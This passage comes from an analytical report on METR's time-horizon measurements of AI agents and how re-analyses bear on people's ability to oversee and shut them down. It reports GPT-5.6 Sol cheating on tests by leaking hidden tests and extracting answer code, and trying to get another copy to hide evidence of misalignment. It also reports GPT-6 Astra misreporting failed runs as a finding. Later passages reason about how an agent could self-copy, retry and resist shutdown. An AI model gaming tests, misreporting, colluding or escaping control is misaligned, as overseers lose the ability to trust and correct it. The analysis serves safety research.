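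The larger suite gave more precise estimates for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. However, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

### Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour ceiling

The next generation of models soon became too capable for TH1.1 to measure well. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. That same month, it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its results, with an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours.

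On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical adjustment that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. At TH1.1's rate of growth since 2023, time horizons would take almost 16 months to grow that much.

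Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed, not measured, how long most of them take people. Claude Opus 4.6 could also do most of the tasks in the suite. Cotra reported that of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra still saw the result as strong evidence of progress, and pointed to agents that had completed well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

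The formula shows why an interval widens so much when a model passes most of the tasks. If the agent rarely fails even on the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to reach the 50% point. Suppose, in an invented example, that β is 0.8 and an agent succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon would be 46 hours, but at an 80% success rate it would be 91 hours. There are only a handful of tasks that long, so solving one more or one fewer could change the success rate by more than ten percentage points and double or halve the estimate.

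In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites the news site The Decoder, gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long.

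A month later, METR did not produce a time horizon for the next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5. In its evaluation before release, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

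By then, METR could no longer reliably measure the growth of the best agents' time horizons with its standard task suite. More than six months passed between the 16-hour warning and the release of TH2. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months during that period, they more than tripled.

The published series has other gaps. METR lacks the staff to test every model and gives time horizons only for models that are already public. On its results page, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models. Anyone using the series to judge whether people can still stop the strongest agents would miss some of them, including any that companies use internally before release.

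### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, cheating complicated the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model on TH1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

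The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

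METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but the result can add only limited evidence for the trend because METR partly used the trend to interpret it.

METR's usual rule, which counts a run as a failure if the agent gets around a restriction, suits an employer who wants the work done properly. It is less clearly suited to someone worried about stopping an agent, because it could understate what the agent can do. Getting around a restriction is a skill, and an agent that uses it to pass a test might also use it on the controls meant to contain it. But a run that steals the answer to a 20-hour task does not show that the agent could have done 20 hours of work, so the highest figure is not a good measure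 of danger either.

METR also suspected that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, the time horizon of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol depends partly on how clearly METR tells it what is not allowed.

METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed similar conduct when using the model internally and told METR about the incidents, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection, an ability that time horizons do not measure.

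OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said that their review had not changed any of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### TH2 and the 3.6-month doubling time

METR released its next set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents did worse on tasks that called for judgement, so the exponential trend describes work whose results are easy to check.

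The best agents could now do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The report gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example. A 40-hour week is more than three times the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an increase of that size takes a little over six months.

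The table compares the doubling times from all three suites and converts each into growth per year.

| Measurement | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1, models since 2024 | 109 days | None reported | 10 times |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
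| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | None reported | 17 times |
| TH2 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 2.1–4.9 months (about 64–149 days) | 10 times |

Growth has clearly been faster in recent years than the original seven-month doubling time implied. It is much less clear that growth sped up again during 2026, because the TH2 interval includes both TH1.1 estimates, one faster than 3.6 months and one slower. Some news reports on the update wrongly said that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the TH1.1 rate since 2023, not the rate METR announced in March 2025.

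Across the interval, growth in time horizons over a year ranges from more than fivefold, with a doubling time of 4.9 months, to more than fiftyfold, with one of 2.1 months. If a company needed a year to build a better system for monitoring its agents and shutting them down, the best agents' time horizons would be 3.6 times as long by the time the system was ready at the original rate, and ten times as long at the rate in the TH2 update. At the faster rate, the company might have designed the system for agents that were no longer in use.

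Measurement errors shift forecasts less when growth is faster. METR calculated early on that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the arrival of a given time horizon by about two years, assuming that time horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, the same error shifts the arrival by one year.

The human times behind TH2 are less reliable than those behind TH1. Most of them are estimates, according to Faisal. The reason is that measuring how long people take on long tasks requires many hours of work. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and people succeeded about half the time, as they did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. It would need about six attempts, or 240 hours of work if the failures took as long as the successes. Eleven such tasks would take more hours than all the human attempts behind TH1.

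Errors in experts' estimates of task length could distort the trend as well as the individual time horizons. If METR's experts overestimated every task by the same percentage, all time horizons would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the percentage error grew with the length of the task. For example, if experts were right about ten-hour tasks but guessed 40 hours for tasks that really took 20, a time horizon that had doubled once would seem to have doubled twice. Time horizons would then be growing half as fast as they appeared to be.

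## How well the growth trend survives re-analysis

Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans change its time horizons a great deal, but they hardly change how fast the horizons grow. ErnestScribbler found this in a robustness check posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026. METR treats the figures as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler carried their uncertainty through to the agents' time horizons and then to the trend.

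The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the 95% intervals around the time horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date when agents reach a given time horizon by a little over four months.

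METR leaves out failed human attempts. Counting them raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish the task. METR defended leaving them out in its January note, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias and asked METR for it. If more skilled professionals attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had attempted them. The newest agents' measured time horizons would then be too short, and real growth would be faster than measured.

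According to METR's note, the long-run doubling time is so stable because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. Misjudging the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two therefore adds or removes only one doubling in 13. The same error matters much more over a short period with only a few doublings. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because METR had measured human times for so few long tasks (five of the 31 in TH1.1).

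Random errors can also distort the recorded lengths of the longest tasks. In a re-analysis for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated.

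Barry added noise to the task lengths, watched how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what they would be with no noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about seven hours and 40 minutes. It barely changed the 50% time horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5, so recent growth would also look slower after the correction. Barry warned against relying on the exact figures, since adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the result.

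### The choice of tasks and of curve

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistical method. METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 supports this. Although most of the tasks stayed the same, the switch shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, more than twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's check. It also changed the time horizons of individual models by as much as 57%. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the tasks it added.

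A few tasks can also greatly change the estimate for a single model. Barry recalculated the time horizons without the 34 tasks that METR has made public. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did exceptionally well, caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores were legitimate.

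METR's estimates also depend on the shape of the curve it fits. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures force the fitted curve to slope more gently, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

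None of this means the formula creates the exponential trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that many different curves relating success to task length give the same exponential growth. But agreement with other benchmarks is weaker support for the trend than it seems. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, argued in a comment on Transformer that those benchmarks also rely on guessed task lengths and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, METR's chart and the other benchmarks could all be wrong in the same direction.

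### Equal multiples are not equal steps

In their October 2026 paper, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated how hard each of TH1.1's 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 AI models, much as exam designers work out a question's difficulty from who gets it right. They then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans need.

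The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test their approach, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models beat a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were almost the same.

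Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. The calculation of time horizons doesn't use the models' release dates, so it cannot create the trend. They also gave each AI model a general ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's trend line may therefore track ability better than it tracks the length of task an agent can do.

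Their finding matters more for extending the trend. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily between tasks of a day and tasks of a month. Cotra suggests it might not, because people can usually divide a month-long project into pieces but can't easily divide a one-hour debugging job. If all large projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by assigning the pieces to one another. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. But if difficulty did level off, agents could move from week-long to year-long projects with little further improvement. A date predicted by extending METR's straight line would then be too late, whereas it would be too early if difficulty rose steeply over part of that range.

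Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI can be said to improve exponentially only if there is a scale whose steps all represent equal amounts of improvement, just as degrees Celsius represent equal differences in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. This objection weakens claims about how fast AI is improving in general, but it weakens the argument about shutdown less, because that argument depends on when agents can do particular dangerous things.

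### Whether growth is exponential or faster

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. One was exponential, two came out faster than exponential, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The four curve shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. In those forecasts, agents reached a one-month time horizon on average in September 2028 with exponential growth and in November 2027 with one of the faster curves. With the curve that levelled off, they almost never reached it. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that an exponential or slightly faster curve would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older data, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.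 METR's later results, including GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week, do rule out a ceiling near the level of early 2026.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports much faster growth when agents are compared with the people METR timed, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The length of the longest tasks on which the best model beat the human success rate doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because people had poor incentives to finish the long tasks. If more of them could have finished, the comparison overstates the agents' relative performance most on those tasks, so the 1.9-month doubling time is probably too short.

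### Success rates above 50%

A person who leaves an agent unsupervised needs to know about much higher success rates than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its 50% time horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

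P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing at any one can ruin the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

Under this model, the time horizon at a success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours, the 80% time horizon is 0.322 × 16, or about 5.2 hours, and the 99% time horizon is about 14 minutes.

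METR's measured 80% time horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The table takes its Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures from Ord's paper, its GPT-5 figures from tdo, its 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from Kwa in his discussion with Moss, and its Claude Opus 4.6 results from Barry.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Measured 80% time horizon | 80% time horizon under Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
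| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |

At least part of the widening gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons may come from how METR measures them. The measured 80% figure falls from a quarter of the 50% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this means agents are becoming able to do long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable. However, METR reads both figures from one curve, and occasional failures on easy tasks push the 50% figure up and the 80% figure down. Barry found that a version in which every model's curve has the same slope predicted unseen tasks best. That version gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes and an 80% time horizon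 of about an hour and 35 minutes, and the ratio between the two is the same for every model.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate by letting the rate rise or fall during a task. The success rate then becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k, where k = 1 gives Ord's model and a lower k means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts k at around 0.6 for most agents and finds that it has changed little as they have improved.

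With k at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour time horizon has an 80% time horizon of about two hours and 25 minutes, and its 99% time horizon is about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes. Hamilton's curve fitted seven of the 14 models better and METR's fitted the other seven better, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, and METR estimates that measuring 99% time horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths.

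A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's scores record whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong, so Hamilton had to infer the falling rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant within each task.

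Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length have also caused disagreement about METR's 80% time horizons. Moss calculated an 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about five minutes on tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. Moss concluded that METR's figures were roughly ten times too high. Kwa replied that METR's curve already accounts for this variation because it includes every task of a given length, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure described average tasks. Barry's model gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's method had treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

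### One long run or many tries

The choice of curve makes an even larger difference for tasks much longer than an agent's time horizon. The table shows the predicted success rates of an agent with a 16-hour time horizon. The last column uses METR's formula with the slope of GPT-5's curve.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
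| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

Suppose an agent could escape human control only by copying itself to another company's servers, hiding there and keeping itself running, without making a mistake that gave it away. If this took 160 hours of skilled human work, an agent with a 16-hour time horizon would usually fail under any of these curves, and its time horizon would make it sound more dangerous than it was. But its chance of success would range from one in 1,000 to more than one in eight, depending on the curve.

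Retrying a task greatly improves an agent's odds of success. Ten independent tries with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The agent in the table has a 10% chance on a task of about 53 hours if its failure rate is constant, or about 118 hours if k is 0.6. With ten tries, it would therefore be more likely than not to complete a task three to seven times as long as its time horizon. Ten copies working in parallel could make those tries in the time one copy takes to make a single try.

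Repeated tries at the same task are not independent, though. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if they were, an AI model's runs at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time. Suppose an agent's 10% average comes from a 50% chance on a fifth of tasks and no chance on the rest. Even with ten tries at each task, it would succeed on only about 20% of them. Trying the same method on ten different targets might come closer to the 65%, since one target may have a weakness that the others lack. A failed try can also alert people, so retrying helps an agent most when its failures go unnoticed.

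### The rate of growth and the number of hours

No re-analysis has overturned the finding that time horizons are growing at least exponentially. Most estimates of the doubling time for recent models lie between three and five and a half months, whether they come from METR's three task suites or from Moss's separate method. The length of any particular model's time horizon is much less certain. Barry's variations put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon between about five and 12 hours, and that range leaves out the uncertainty from which tasks METR happened to choose.

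When forecasting a distant date, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than uncertainty about today's time horizon. Across the interval that Kinniment and colleagues gave for the doubling time, another tenfold increase would take between seven and 16 months, a spread of nine months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would move the date by about four months. Today's horizon matters more to someone deciding how long to leave a particular agent unsupervised, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the published estimates at 80% reliability differ by a factor of more than 20.

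## Results on messy tasks and in other kinds of work

Re-analysing METR's data cannot show how agents do on work that its task suites leave out. Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal, and software can score them. Real work is often messier, with unclear goals, other people involved, slow feedback and irreversible mistakes. Agents do worse on messy work than on tidy tasks of the same length. Limited evidence suggests that they improve at both at similar rates, so messiness may delay what METR's trend predicts without preventing it.

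### Messiness scores in METR's original paper

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in TH1 on 16 messiness factors, such as whether a task was novel, whether it limited the agent's resources and whether its environment changed while the agent worked. Messy tasks may also be longer, so the researchers controlled for length and found that agents still did much worse on the messier tasks.

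Kwa and colleagues picked the factors partly with the weaknesses of current models in mind, so some of this drop is unsurprising. That choice casts less doubt on their finding that performance improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones.

If the trends are parallel, messiness delays each date by a fixed amount. Suppose an agent's time horizon on messy tasks is one eighth of its time horizon on clean ones, a figure invented for illustration. A factor of eight is three doublings, so agents would reach any given time horizon on messy tasks 21 months later than on clean ones at the original doubling time of seven months, or just under 11 months later at 3.6 months. If time horizons doubled more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones, the delay would keep growing.

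Even the messier tasks in TH1 had automatic scoring, which makes them less messy than much of what people do at work. Kwa and colleagues therefore did not rule out much slower growth in time horizons on the full range of a software engineer's work.

They also read the transcripts of 63 failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks. Agents still seemed to struggle when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to find information that nobody had pointed out to them.

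### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Automatic scoring can make agents look better than they are. In 2025, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. It also found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, which was hard to reconcile with the first result because many of their tasks took about an hour.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. This is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon would predict, so the tasks were not unusually hard.

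The researchers then read 15 of the agent's code changes, and none was good enough for the project to use without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four did not include adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job properly. The researchers estimated, very roughly by their own account, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

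Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so an agent might do better on projects where nobody cares about documentation. The researchers also judged the code themselves instead of asking the maintainers.

In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

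METR adjusted that figure for inconsistency among the maintainers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so an agent with 34% approval would get 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

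Some rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was in code quality.

METR didn't conclude that agents couldn't pass review. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems.

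METR found only weak evidence that agents were improving more slowly under human review than under automatic scoring. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that had been the best of their time, it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, agents improved faster under human review.

Rejections on this scale can shorten a time horizon by much more than half. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours under automatic scoring, and its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on TH1. If reviewers reject 20% of its passing work at every task length, the agent has to pass the tests 62.5% of the time for half of its attempts to be acceptable, which it does only on tasks of up to about 8.5 hours.

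| Share of passing work that reviewers reject | Test pass rate needed | 50% time horizon under review | Delay if time horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 20% | 62.5% | 8.5 hours | 3.3 months |
| 30% | 71% | 5.2 hours | 5.9 months |
| 40% | 83% | 2.2 hours | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 100% | None | Until reviewers reject less |

At a rejection rate of 50%, the agent would have to pass every test to succeed half the time, so it would have no 50% time horizon. METR's maintainers rejected about that share, but they were judging small changes written by models that are now more than a year old. The calculation shows how much the time horizon depends on the standard of success. Those agents may still have been useful, since a reviewer who sends work back with comments may soon get an acceptable version.

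Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have mattered little in METR's study, where the maintainers looked at failed attempts at 27 of the tasks and found a valid solution to only one.

### Costly tasks and tasks that need judgement

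METR's November 2026 update showed a pattern in newer models similar to the one for messiness scores. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on others of the same length, but the doubling times were similar.

Agents fell further behind experts where feedback was slow or unclear. In one task, agents designed new evaluations of AI models, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A person who designs an evaluation may not learn whether it measures anything useful until long after writing it. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

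The verdict on the evaluations is probably too harsh for the newest models. According to the same report, METR rated models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. So agents are improving at this kind of work too, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

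One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where software can immediately check an answer and reward the model if it is correct. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. If this is the main cause, agents could keep improving quickly at checkable work while their judgement improves more slowly.

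The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI can take over AI research, which depends heavily on judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it cannot. METR's time horizons are most informative about the coding parts of such research and less informative about choosing what to investigate.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch has also given models tasks that its employees do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges them by the standards it applies to its staff. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a round with six models and 11 tasks.

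In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that work by the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to that point, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

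The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 included too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. By contrast, an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only its conclusions could easily have believed that finding.

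Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Yet two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

These results cover one organisation's work, and an all-or-nothing standard can hide a lot of progress. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks are ones AI still fails, so the average score will tend to understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

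AI companies' internal data also suggest shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) calculates that 80% time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

### How time horizons differ between domains

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons can also differ by a large factor between kinds of work. But some of the difference comes from how people measure task length. On SWE-bench Verified, time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may understate how long the easier tasks would take a contractor who is new to the code.

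This would make growth look too fast, as would the possible errors in the human times behind TH2. Comparisons between domains are therefore safest when the same kind of person has done the tasks in each.

The strongest model in one domain may not be the strongest in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index, a record at the time. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. These scores don't convert directly into hours of human work.

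Progress can be fast outside coding as well. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of their games of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at the basic difficulty, whereas models struggled to win six months earlier. Players can't take back a bad move, and a single defeat ends the attempt, but the rules are fixed and players soon see the effect of most choices. This suggests that irreversible mistakes are a smaller obstacle to agents when feedback is clear.

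Freelance work has been much harder for AI agents. A commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent had automated 2.5% of the work, and GPT-5 had automated 1.7%. In almost half of the failures, the work was finished but below a professional standard, and in about another third, the files were incomplete or unusable. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, so the percentages are out of date, but the failures resemble those that Epoch saw in late 2026.

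An AI system's skill at cybersecurity matters most to whether people can stop it, because an agent that can break into other computers may be able to run copies of itself there. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If time horizons in cybersecurity doubled every 3.6 months, like those on TH2, the open-weight model's time horizon would be between a quarter and a third as long as the best closed model's.

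The lag also matters for shutdown because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every customer at once. If the lag stays the same, a dangerous cyber skill will appear in an open-weight model six or seven months after it first appears in a closed one.

### Evading people and doing harm quickly

An agent trying to resist being shut down would face most of the difficulties of messy work. People would react to what it did. It might not learn that they had noticed it until they shut it down, and it could not undo a mistake that gave it away. Time horizons measured on clean tasks therefore probably overstate how well current agents could resist shutdown.

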